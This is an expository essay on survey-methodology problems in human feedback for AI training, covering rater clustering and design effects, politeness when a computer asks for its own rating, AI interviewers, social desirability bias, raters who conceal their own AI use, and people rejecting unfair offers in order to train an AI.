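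If a new chatbot wins 53% of the 3,000 comparisons, a developer who treats the labels as independent will calculate a 95% interval of 51.2% to 54.8% and conclude that raters prefer the new chatbot. With 508 effective labels, the interval is 48.7% to 57.3%, so raters could prefer the old one.

The formula applies to raters as well as interviewers because it depends only on how strongly the answers resemble each other, but ρ is harder to interpret for raters. An interviewer collects other people's answers, so if respondents are assigned to interviewers at random, any resemblance between the answers comes from the interviewer. A rater gives all fifty answers herself, and they may resemble each other because her tastes are consistent. If she prefers brevity, for example, she will often, and rightly, choose the shorter output. A high ρ among raters therefore doesn't prove that being asked changed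 their answers.

A low ρ doesn't rule out a bias that all raters share, because such a bias adds nothing to the differences between them. In the cover-letter case, for example, the raters all leaned towards praise. The design effect measures only how much precision the developer loses through clustering.

The size of ρ also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. On a scale from 1 to 5, strict raters give low scores to everything, which produces a high ρ for the average score. But if each rater scores the old and new chatbots equally often, her strictness lowers both averages by the same amount and doesn't affect the difference between them. Strictness doesn't affect paired comparisons either, where the only rater effects come from tastes and habits that favour one chatbot's outputs.

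Labels can cluster by item as well as by rater. If the 3,000 labels cover only 100 pairs of outputs, the developer learns a lot about those pairs but much less about how the chatbots compare on new prompts. The formula above doesn't account for clustering by item when it is applied only to raters.

The nearest equivalent of a survey interviewer may be the person who briefs the raters. Beullens and Loosveldt point out that interviewers who work in the same area may have attended the same training sessions and briefings. If one team leader trains 20 raters who give 50 labels each, that briefing influences 1,000 labels. A ρ of 0.01 within such teams would produce a design effect of about 11.

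Rating tasks also have features that seem to encourage clustering. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (2025), which draws on 29,000 values of ρ from 28 countries, found that questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters are especially susceptible to interviewer effects, as are questions that come late in an interview. RLHF raters often answer questions about preferences, many of them late in a long session.

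### Estimating ρ by dealing out items at random

Interviewers usually work close to home, so a high ρ in a survey may only mean that people in the same town think alike. Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers would separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the area. According to *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, this is usually impractical in a national survey, because every interviewer would have to work in every area. In three quarters of the countries it covers, interviewers visited 1.26 regions or fewer on average.

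Beullens and Loosveldt therefore adjusted for region and population density instead. In the countries with the highest values of ρ, the adjustment removed little of the variation between interviewers, which suggests that most of it was not due to geography. They also cite Schnell and Kreuter's *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (2005), which used a crime survey with several interviewers working in each area. Schnell and Kreuter attributed more of the design effect to the interviewers than to the areas.

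AI developers have an easier task, since software can assign comparisons to raters at random. Without random assignment, a rater who received mostly coding questions might favour the new chatbot because it is better at coding, and analysts would mistake that for her personal leaning. Random assignment also prevents generous raters from systematically receiving the long outputs.

The developer can then estimate ρ from the spread of the raters' averages. Suppose that 60 raters each judge 50 randomly dealt pairs and that the new chatbot wins half of all comparisons. If raters did not differ, chance alone would still make their individual shares vary, with a variance of 0.25 / 50 = 0.005 (a standard deviation of 7 percentage points). Suppose the actual variance is 0.0295, a standard deviation of 17 points. The ratio of the two variances is the design effect, 5.9, and solving the formula for ρ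 gives:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{5.9 - 1}{50 - 1} = 0.1$$

The estimate is rough when there are few raters. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that most had only 30 to 40 interviewers, too few for stable estimates of ρ. With 60 raters, the 95% interval for the design effect in this example runs from about 4.2 to 8.8, so the 3,000 labels could be equivalent to between 340 and 710 independent labels. Giving some pairs to several raters also helps, because it shows the developer how much people disagree about identical outputs.

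### When a computer asks about its own performance

Chatbots often ask users to rate an answer in the same window where it appeared, so users give their ratings to the system they are rating. When the one being rated is a person, people tend to be more polite if they give the feedback directly. For example, a diner is more likely to praise a mediocre meal to the chef than to a friend.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people extend this courtesy to machines. Thirty participants worked with a text-based computer and then answered questions about its performance. One group answered on the same computer, another on an identical computer and a third on paper. The first group gave more positive ratings than either of the others. Its ratings were also more uniform, as one would expect if people were giving a polite stock answer. A second experiment,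 with another 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

The computer tutored participants on 20 facts about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. Afterwards it told every participant that eight answers were correct and displayed praise for its own teaching, so it was obvious what a polite response would be. The text-based version otherwise avoided human touches and never used the word "I". Participants denied treating the computer like a person.

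Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. CASA ("computers are social actors") is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. Heyselaar reports that the original scores were 5.6 when people gave ratings on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In her replication, both groups gave an average of 5.7, and ratings given on the same computer were no more uniform than those given on a different one.

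Heyselaar's explanation is that computers have lost their novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day had rarely seen one behave socially. But the original study had only ten people in each group, and experiments that small often exaggerate an effect or find one by luck. She also suggests that participants may now assume that all computers share data online, and so were polite to both. A paper questionnaire might have exposed this, but she left it out because the switch from screen to paper could itself change the answers.

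The replication makes an effect as large as the original very unlikely for desktop computers, but it can't rule out a small one. The difference between the groups could be as much as a third of a standard deviation in either direction, a range that includes the average effect of explicit demand cues, 0.21 standard deviations.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried a similar experiment with robots. At a German military university, 107 students chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about their pets and favourite colours. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet read out questions about how likeable Pepper was. Pepper's average rating on a five-point scale was 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither difference from the 3.05 was statistically significant, and politeness should have made the tablet's figure the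 lowest.

Leichtmann and Nitsch also review other attempts, most of which found weaker effects than Nass and colleagues did. In one, people rated a smartphone just as highly when they answered on that phone as when they answered on another phone from the laboratory, but lower when they answered on their own. In another, participants who had met a life-sized virtual character rated him as more competent, but not friendlier or more natural, when he asked the questions himself. Together, these experiments suggest that politeness to machines is weaker and less consistent than the original results implied, but most are small, so they don't show that it is absent.

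### Would people be polite to a chatbot?

No one appears to have published a version of this experiment that compares a modern conversational AI asking for its own rating with a neutral form asking for the same rating. Researchers disagree about what it would show. Heyselaar expects politeness towards any technology to fade as people get used to it. Petrasch and Jucks (2026) expect social rules to apply to chatbots in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, because chatbots are still new and give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

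Their own experiment concerns a different social habit. They showed 327 students scripted conversations between a student and ChatGPT's voice function that each ended with an ambiguous remark, such as "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants who knew that the cafeteria had been closed tended to expect the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm, although the voice was neutral and the chatbot had no way of knowing about the closure. People make the same mistake with each other. The experiment shows that a human habit can carry over to chatbots, but it does not show that users flatter them.

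Other evidence is just as indirect. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), an analysis of chat logs, found that users often thank a chatbot, typically in their last message. Someone can thank a chatbot out of habit and still rate it honestly. Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, gave 32 people a small robot to keep at home for three days. They came to see it as more humanlike but were no more considerate towards it afterwards in a task that involved leaving it a choice of objects.

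A company with many users could easily test whether ratings depend on who or what asks for them. It would randomly assign users to rate an answer at the request of the chatbot that gave it, at the request of a chatbot with a different name, or on a plain form with no personality. About 400 ratings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The plain form is needed because, as in Heyselaar's replication, people might be equally polite to both chatbots, and comparing only the chatbots would not reveal that politeness.

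If such politeness exists, its effect on training will depend on how the developer uses the ratings. A user who compares two answers from the same chatbot has the same reason to be polite about both, so the effect should cancel out. Politeness could do more harm when a developer compares the average ratings of two versions of the chatbot. Users may find it harder to criticise a warm, chatty version than a terse one, and the developer would then mistake their reluctance for evidence that warmth improves the answers.

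### AI systems as research interviewers

Developers and social scientists have begun to use chatbots to interview people at length. One attraction is that people might be more candid with a machine, which cannot think less of them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that respondents are more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated questionnaires than with human interviewers. But it also describes work by Rhim and colleagues, who found that a more conversational chatbot led people to reveal more about themselves and slightly increased social desirability bias. A chatty interviewer may put people at ease while also making them care more about the impression they give.

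The topic and the respondent's trust also matter. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarises earlier studies in which people who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose information and trying less to manage the impression they made. It also cites work suggesting that distrust of algorithms may outweigh this effect in high-stakes settings such as healthcare.

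Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, were the first to directly compare data quality in AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned 41 university students to chat by text with either a trained human interviewer or an AI system about times when they had needed help with their studies. The students knew which they had. The AI system asked more than twice as many questions per interview and obtained about 65% more text. Two coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

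Only students in the AI group used the button to skip a question, 22 times in all. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine than a person, or they may have tired of the questions, since the AI system asked far more of them. Skipping could improve the data if students who talk to a human invent an answer to avoid seeming rude. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured the length, specificity and relevance of the answers and had no way to check whether they were true.

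Other studies ask people how they felt about the interview. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one, including on topics such as crime and personal finances. In the second wave of that small study, six people said they were more comfortable with the AI, compared with none in the first. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, with compassion somewhat lower than the rest. Comfort may help people answer honestly, but these ratings don't measure whether they did. The ratings are also feedback on an AI system, and respondents could have been too kind.

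An AI interviewer also changes the statistics of interviewer effects. With 40 human interviewers, some have habits that push answers up and others have habits that push them down, and these differences show up in ρ. If one AI model conducts every interview, there are no differences between interviewers to measure. Any habit of that model, such as following up cheerful remarks more often than gloomy ones, affects all the answers and becomes part of the shared bias. To detect it, a researcher would have to assign people at random to AI interviewers that differ in model, wording or manner. Guven and colleagues point out that the provider of a commercial model may update it without notice, so the first and second halves of a study may in effect have different interviewers.

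These issues are particularly relevant when a developer interviews people about AI. Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool called Anthropic Interviewer and tested it by interviewing 1,250 professionals about working with AI. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026) describes a much larger study that the company announced in March 2026, in which an AI interviewer collected the views of nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, users knew before agreeing to take part that the company would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details.

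The newsletter Savvymonk reports that Anthropic acknowledged several limits. All the respondents were users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe. An AI system classified the answers, which adds a layer of interpretation. The interview also asked about people's hopes for AI before their concerns, which may have put them in a positive frame of mind. Only the last limit is a form of reactivity, and Anthropic could measure it by reversing the order for a random half of the respondents.

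The interviewer may also have influenced the answers, since Anthropic's users were telling an AI system what they thought of AI. The answers covered AI in general rather than Claude alone, so politeness towards Claude is less of a concern than if Claude had asked users to rate it. Anthropic could test for an interviewer effect by giving some respondents the same questions on a plain form.

### A separate and neutral channel

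The practical remedy is to collect ratings outside the conversation with the system. The form should have no name, face or personality, and its question should be worded "How useful was this answer?" rather than "How did I do?" Unlike the computer in the experiment by Nass and colleagues, the system should not comment on its own performance beforehand. Any human interviewer should have no visible stake in the product.

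*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) followed this approach in part. An AI system interviewed participants about their work, and the participants then evaluated the experience in a separate Google form. The paper draws conclusions only about how clear, comfortable and convenient people found the interviews, not about the accuracy or depth of their answers. It also notes that the study had no comparison group with human interviewers.

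The benefit of a separate channel is uncertain. It lowered ratings by about a point in the experiment by Nass and colleagues but had no effect in Heyselaar's replication, and no one has measured its effect for chatbots. It also can't remove courtesy towards the people who made the system. Leichtmann and Nitsch asked participants how much they had thought about "the human behind the machine" while rating Pepper, and the average answer was slightly above the middle of the scale. A user who fills in a form on a company's website may also think of the system's makers.

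A separate form is easy to build, but fewer users will probably follow a link than click a thumb beneath an answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The form could then reduce a small politeness effect but make the raters much less representative. Before switching, a developer can send a random half of its users to the form, leave the rest with the thumbs, and ask both groups the same question. The comparison should cover who responds as well as what they say, since a lower average on the form could mean that people were more honest or that satisfied users did not open it.

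## Social desirability: ratings given to look good

A plain web form removes the interviewer, but social desirability bias can remain because the person filling it in may still want to look good to other people or to herself. Privacy can help only if she is worried about other people.

### Impression management and self-deception

Nederhof's *Methods of coping with social desirability bias* treats the bias as the combined result of deceiving others and deceiving oneself. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ruth, have to say whether a chatbot's joke about immigrants is harmful. Ana thinks it is harmless but marks it as harmful because her team leader may read her labels. Editing an answer for an audience in this way is called impression management. Ruth's label comes from self-deception. She thinks of herself as someone who would never enjoy such a joke, so she talks herself out of her first reaction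 and sincerely concludes that the joke is harmful.

Ana would have no reason to change the label if nobody could trace it to her, but Ruth would give the same label even if she were anonymous and alone. Krumpal (2011) explains in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* that people who deceive themselves give answers mainly for their own benefit.

Whether Ruth's label is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. It is a misleading guide to which jokes users enjoy. But if the developer wants a considered opinion about what a chatbot should say, Ruth's second thoughts may be more useful than her first reaction.

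*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds fear of concrete penalties to these two motives. A survey respondent may worry about losing welfare payments, and a paid rater about losing work. Anonymity helps with this fear too, provided people believe their answers are anonymous.

In *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), Stocké argues that the bias occurs only when three conditions hold together: the respondent wants approval, thinks others could learn her answer, and believes they would approve of one answer more than another. Krumpal reports that a survey on racial attitudes supported this prediction. The theory fits Ana well, but not Ruth, whose bias doesn't depend on anyone else learning her answer.

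### Surveys in which researchers knew the truth

Many studies of desirability bias compare two ways of asking and assume that the method with more embarrassing answers produces more honest ones. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) instead checked answers against university records. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, and asked them about flattering and unflattering facts from their academic history.

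Graduates who answered on the web disclosed more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Graduates who used the automated telephone system fell in between. The records matter because careless clicking can also produce extra "confessions", but it would have made the web answers less accurate.

The graduates' actual records also influenced which questions they found sensitive. Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, separates questions that are sensitive for everyone, such as income, from those that are sensitive only for people with a particular answer. Someone who has never failed a course can say so comfortably. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) similarly find in their review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing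 to report.

Their review also gives three reasons a question may be sensitive. It may intrude on private matters, expose the respondent to consequences if others learn the answer, or have an answer that violates a social norm. A rater who judges a chatbot's output rarely has to reveal private facts, so social norms are usually the main concern.

The errors can be very large. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite an analysis in which 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-reported it. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study of Ugandan businesses in which 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. Across the studies the review compares, errors mostly run in the flattering direction. People who have done something disreputable often deny it, while people who haven't seldom confess to it, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

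Privacy removes only part of the bias. Bursztyn and colleagues also describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, in which researchers randomly assigned people to telephone or web interviews and checked their answers against the electoral register. Over-reporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web, about a third lower, while under-reporting was 0.3% in both. Web respondents who still falsely claimed to have voted may have been protecting their self-image, distrusting the researchers, or remembering an earlier election.

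Feedback on AI consists mostly of opinions, which researchers can't check against a record of what people truly think. They can only show that answers change with the setting. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* reports a Pew comparison in which telephone respondents were 14 percentage points more likely than web respondents to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination, and 18 points more likely to say they were satisfied with their own family life. Both gaps are consistent with desirability bias, but the comparison alone can't show which answers were sincere.

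### What a promise of anonymity adds

A paid rater usually works alone at a screen, but that doesn't make her anonymous. The developer stores her labels under an ID, partly to check their quality. Raters may have good reason to doubt a promise of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research from 2013 showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which looked anonymous, could reveal who the workers were. They also cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of Americans.

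The evidence on promises of anonymity is thin. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people seem more willing to admit drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them of anonymity. But in an experiment using games about sharing money and trust, whether the experimenter could identify participants had no significant effect. Emphasising anonymity can also backfire by making the question seem dangerous.

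*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, a small pilot study from 2025, illustrates how an anonymous survey can reach people who avoid an interview. About a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted in the survey that they had used it to plagiarise. Only one of the 15 students who were offered an interview accepted. Some may have feared exposure, but an interview also takes longer than a survey.

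For raters like Ruth, the developer has to make the unflattering answer easier to accept. Survey researchers sometimes use a forgiving introduction, such as "Some people find jokes like this harmless and others find them offensive." Such introductions have inconsistent effects. In experiments that Yan summarises, they raised reports of academic cheating by 31% to 68%, but raised reports of drink-driving in one experiment and lowered them in two. An introduction that makes one answer sound normal may also lead raters to think that the developer wants it.

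### Feedback tasks with an approved answer

Stocké's conditions suggest that desirability bias should have little effect when a rater has to say which of two programs runs correctly or which sum is right, because no answer makes her look kinder or more moral. But she may be embarrassed to admit that she doesn't understand the code, so she could choose "can't tell" too rarely.

When raters label hate speech, many will feel that calling a borderline remark hateful is safer than defending it. A rater comparing love scenes may choose the tamer one if she thinks a colleague will see her choice. If she is comparing two outputs about abortion, she may pick the balanced one because fair-minded people are supposed to, even though she would rather read the one that agrees with her.

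The direction of this bias is harder to predict for warmth. A rater may choose gentle criticism of a poem to look kind, or blunt criticism to look resilient. Krumpal notes that norms differ between groups, so raters from different backgrounds may edit their answers in opposite directions, and those shifts would partly cancel out.

The distortion in ratings also depends on how many raters privately hold the disapproved view, since only they have a reason to hide their preference. Suppose a user asks for a joke about immigrants, and one output is a mild joke while the other is a refusal. Suppose also that one in five of the raters who privately prefer the joke marks the refusal instead.

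| Raters who privately prefer the joke | True share for the refusal | Recorded share for the refusal | Added to the refusal's reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 1.25 |

The same tendency to hide an opinion does the most harm when nearly everyone shares that opinion. In the last row, most raters still choose the joke, but the reward model greatly underestimates how much they prefer it. After training on many such pairs, the chatbot would decline more often than users want.

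These predictions are based on an analogy with surveys where the true answers were known. Those surveys asked people about their own conduct, whereas a rater judges a text and reveals herself only indirectly, so the effect on labels could be much smaller.

A developer can test for social desirability bias by telling a random half of the raters that their team leader will review their labels by name, and the other half that the developer will remove all identifiers before anyone reads the labels. Both statements have to be true. With one label per rater, about 1,600 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. Both groups should also judge some code. If the code labels also differ between the groups, the likely reason is that raters work less carefully when nobody can identify them.

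### Raters who hide their own use of AI

Developers also ask raters about themselves, including whether they used a chatbot to do the work. A rater who pastes both outputs into a chatbot and copies its answer is supplying another model's judgement. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from a popular online research platform, and 34% reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. The true figure is higher if some participants hid their use.

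Some evidence suggests that people hide their AI use. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2025) surveyed 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said they used it, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students and their peers belong to the same population, the two figures should roughly agree.

If 90% is correct, a third of the students who used AI denied it. But students may also overestimate how much others use it, perhaps because they hear more about classmates who use AI than about those who don't. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, and both could be true.

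The researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the result. The students mostly mentioned shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* Kale told The Hechinger Report that students also don't want their peers to think they're dishonest. These explanations support desirability bias, but the students were interpreting a result the researchers had already shown them, and people's explanations of behaviour are often plausible guesses.

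Some students may lie about using AI because they fear punishment. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says some teachers threaten harsh consequences for using it. A paid rater whose contract forbids chatbots has the same reason to deny using one, so a developer should treat her denial as weak evidence that she didn't.

### When stated priorities and ratings disagree

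People often say they want one thing and reward another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows why this is not always desirability bias, where people state a priority because it sounds respectable but rate according to what they really prefer.

In PRISM, a public dataset, 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. They then talked to chatbots and scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered the same opening message, so the researchers who analysed the data could see which features of a response went with a higher score from the same person for the same request.

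Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5, but a typical difference between responses in phrases expressing caution added only 0.05 points to a response's score on a 100-point scale. Length, which the questionnaire never mentioned, added 5.56 points. This contrast could make the participants seem insincere.

Chen and colleagues then examined whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found no relationship on average when they measured each quality by features of the text, such as cautious phrases for safety or numbers and names for factuality. But when they measured it by how highly other participants had rated the model that wrote the response, people who gave a quality higher priority did reward it more. This relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

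Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor measures. Cautious phrases were almost unrelated to how safe participants judged a response to be, so someone can sincerely value safety and still ignore such phrases. The evidence is limited because models that people rated highly on one quality tended to score highly on all of them, and because an average over many raters is a steadier measure than a word count.

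Chen and colleagues considered limited self-knowledge, poor measures, averaging and changes of context as explanations, but not desirability bias. They compared each person's priorities with that person's own average, so someone who exaggerated the importance of every quality equally to look good would not have affected the result. People could still have exaggerated the importance of safety in particular.

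Agreement between participants' stated priorities and their ratings doesn't prove honesty either. Someone who wants to appear responsible can say that safety matters and then give the careful response a high score. To detect this, a developer would have to vary who can see the answers. A random half of the participants could state their priorities privately. If they rated safety as less important than the others did, the difference would point to impression management.

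Concrete questions may avoid part of the problem. In their written comments, some PRISM participants asked for shorter or longer responses. Those who asked for shorter ones gave less credit for length in other conversations, including later ones. Their relative priorities among the abstract qualities did not detectably predict how much credit they gave for length. The socially desirable answer is also less obvious for "Would you like shorter answers?" than for "Is safety important to you?"

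### Why personality scales cannot correct labels

Psychologists have written questionnaires that measure how strongly a person tends to give socially desirable answers. According to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*, the most common one until the 1990s was the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which has 33 true-or-false statements. Paulhus's 40-item inventory from 1991 gives separate scores for impression management and for honest but inflated self-views. A developer might hope to give this inventory to raters and adjust the labels of those who score high.

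The adjustment would rely on a score that stays the same whether a rater is judging hate speech or arithmetic, but Tourangeau and Yan found that misreporting depends largely on the situation. If the developer shifts all her labels by the same amount to correct the ones on hate speech, it will distort the ones on arithmetic. In Stocké's theory, too, a rater's wish for approval affects her answers only if she also lacks privacy and sees one answer as the approved one.

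High scores on a social desirability scale are also ambiguous. A person who says she always admits her mistakes may be flattering herself or telling the truth. Considerate people might score highly and also sincerely prefer considerate chatbots, in which case adjusting their labels for their scores would remove a real preference.

Even an accurate social desirability scale would not correct the most damaging bias, which is the bias all raters share. The developer would estimate the correction by comparing raters with high and low scores on the scale. If all raters change their labels on a racist joke by the same amount to look good, that comparison shows no difference, and the correction removes none of the bias.

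### Model raters show a similar bias

Developers also use language models to rate outputs, because models are much cheaper than people. A model has no job to lose or colleagues to impress, but it learns from human text and feedback, so it can still reproduce the ratings people give to look good. Using a model for sensitive questions therefore may not avoid this bias.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied the number of questions per session. When a session had 20 questions rather than one, GPT-4's answers described a more outgoing, conscientious and emotionally stable personality. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Given just five questions, GPT-4 identified their source as a personality test more than 90% of the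 time. Telling GPT-4 in advance that the questions came from a personality test shifted its answers even when the session had only one question.

Rewording the items so that agreement was unflattering cut the shift by about half. These experiments date from 2023, and developers have since replaced the models. Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that the bias came from the training text and RLHF. If he is right, human raters' desirability bias could pass into a model and then into the labels it produces.

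*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eleven models, using short descriptions of imaginary people and situations. Such descriptions vary several details at once, which makes it harder for respondents to see that a study is about prejudice. Earlier research suggests that this reduces desirability bias. Each of the four surveys had about 500 participants. In one, they imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property.

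People rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men. Most of the models tuned to follow instructions rated them slightly higher. The largest Llama model rated them 0.18 points lower before this tuning and 0.05 points higher after it.

Despite the favourable ratings, the tuned models tended to choose stereotypical answers when Weeber and colleagues asked questions that the given text left unanswered, especially about age, physical appearance and social class. In open-ended writing, models produced more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approved responses that the models learned in training.

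They did not test that mechanism directly, and the results vary. One Mistral model already favoured transgender women by 0.17 points before tuning, and tuning barely changed this. The surveys and the other tests also covered different situations. Still, a developer who wants to know how people would judge such cases can't assume that a model will give the same answers.

Methods that reduce social desirability bias in people work unevenly on models. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer political questions as simulated Americans and compared their answers with a real survey. Wording the questions more neutrally and asking what "this respondent" would think brought two of the models closer to the human answers. Encouraging sincerity made no consistent difference. Most of the average improvements varied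 too much across the ten questions for the researchers to expect similar gains on new questions.

On every question where Chapala and colleagues identified a socially desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one. A model that gives such answers too often may therefore lean left rather than favour socially approved answers in general. A developer could distinguish these explanations by adding questions where left and right agree on the respectable answer, such as whether people should return a lost wallet.

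## What people do differently when they know they are training an AI

A rater may change her answers because she knows an AI will learn from them, even if she isn't trying to please anyone or protect her image. Research on this motive is recent, but psychologists have long suspected that people behave differently simply because someone is studying them.

The best-known example of measurement reactivity comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. According to the textbook story, the women who assembled relays there worked faster after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Researchers attributed this to the attention the women were getting and named it the Hawthorne effect.

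The original records of the Hawthorne lighting experiments mostly don't support the story that workers produced more because they were being studied. Levitt and List (2009) analysed these records, which most experts thought had been destroyed, in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* Output rose on the Mondays when the engineers changed the lighting, but it rose just as much on other Mondays, because workers always produced little on Saturdays. In the second round, the engineers experimented in only one of the three rooms, yet output rose in the other two as well. Levitt and List did find weak signs of a subtler effect. By one estimate, output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began.

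Newer studies also have mixed results. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve found a significant difference in behaviour among people who had answered questions about it or knew they were being observed. The results varied so much that the reviewers doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect, so developers can't use this research to derive a standard correction for ratings.

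Questions can also change what people do later, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests of whether people act differently after someone asks what they intend or expect to do. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, and larger for behaviour that is easy or socially desirable. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* gives the example of students who reported 12% more exercise two months after researchers asked about their intentions. The students reported the exercise themselves, so some of the increase may be social desirability bias.

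The effect of asking questions on behavior looks smaller in health research. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review, it averages 0.14 standard deviations for students and 0.05 for everyone else. In a commentary on the paper by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) conclude that the case for using the effect in public health is limited. Still, asking raters how much they value honesty before they compare outputs may push them slightly towards the honest one, so it is safer to ask afterwards.

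### Turning down money to teach an AI

Rating an AI differs from the Hawthorne and health studies because the answers affect how the system behaves later. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis used the ultimatum game to test whether this matters. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

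In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had each participant respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told another 103 nothing about training. The training group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

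The training group rejected more unfair offers, defined as $1 to $3. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often participants accepted unfair offers.

Rejecting an offer cost participants a small amount of real money. The bonus was 5% of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 meant losing 15 cents if the computer picked that round. With 24 rounds, the expected loss was about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop training the AI to be fair if it cost them more. Most raters, however, lose nothing by choosing output A over output B, so they have even less financial reason not to act on such motives.

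Participants in the first experiment could also have been training the AI to make them better offers later. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would face it, and told 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected unfair offers more often than the uninformed group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ detectably from each other. They also rejected fair offers more often, mainly those of $4.

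These effects are not directly comparable with the much smaller average of 0.21 standard deviations for explicit demand cues, because each participant's acceptance rate is an average over 12 decisions on unfair offers. Averaging removes much of the random noise, which makes the standardised difference larger than it would be for a single choice.

People who train an AI for others may expect others to return the favour. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version of the study in which no participant would ever encounter the trained AI. The results were very similar, which makes this explanation less likely.

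### Was it the training or the audience?

The webcam icon raises a different doubt, because people reject unfair offers more often when someone else will know about it. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, an experiment with modified ultimatum games, participants decided whether to accept 2 yuan out of 10. The rejection rate was 31.3% when neither the proposer nor the experimenter would learn of the decision, and 52.6% when the proposer would.

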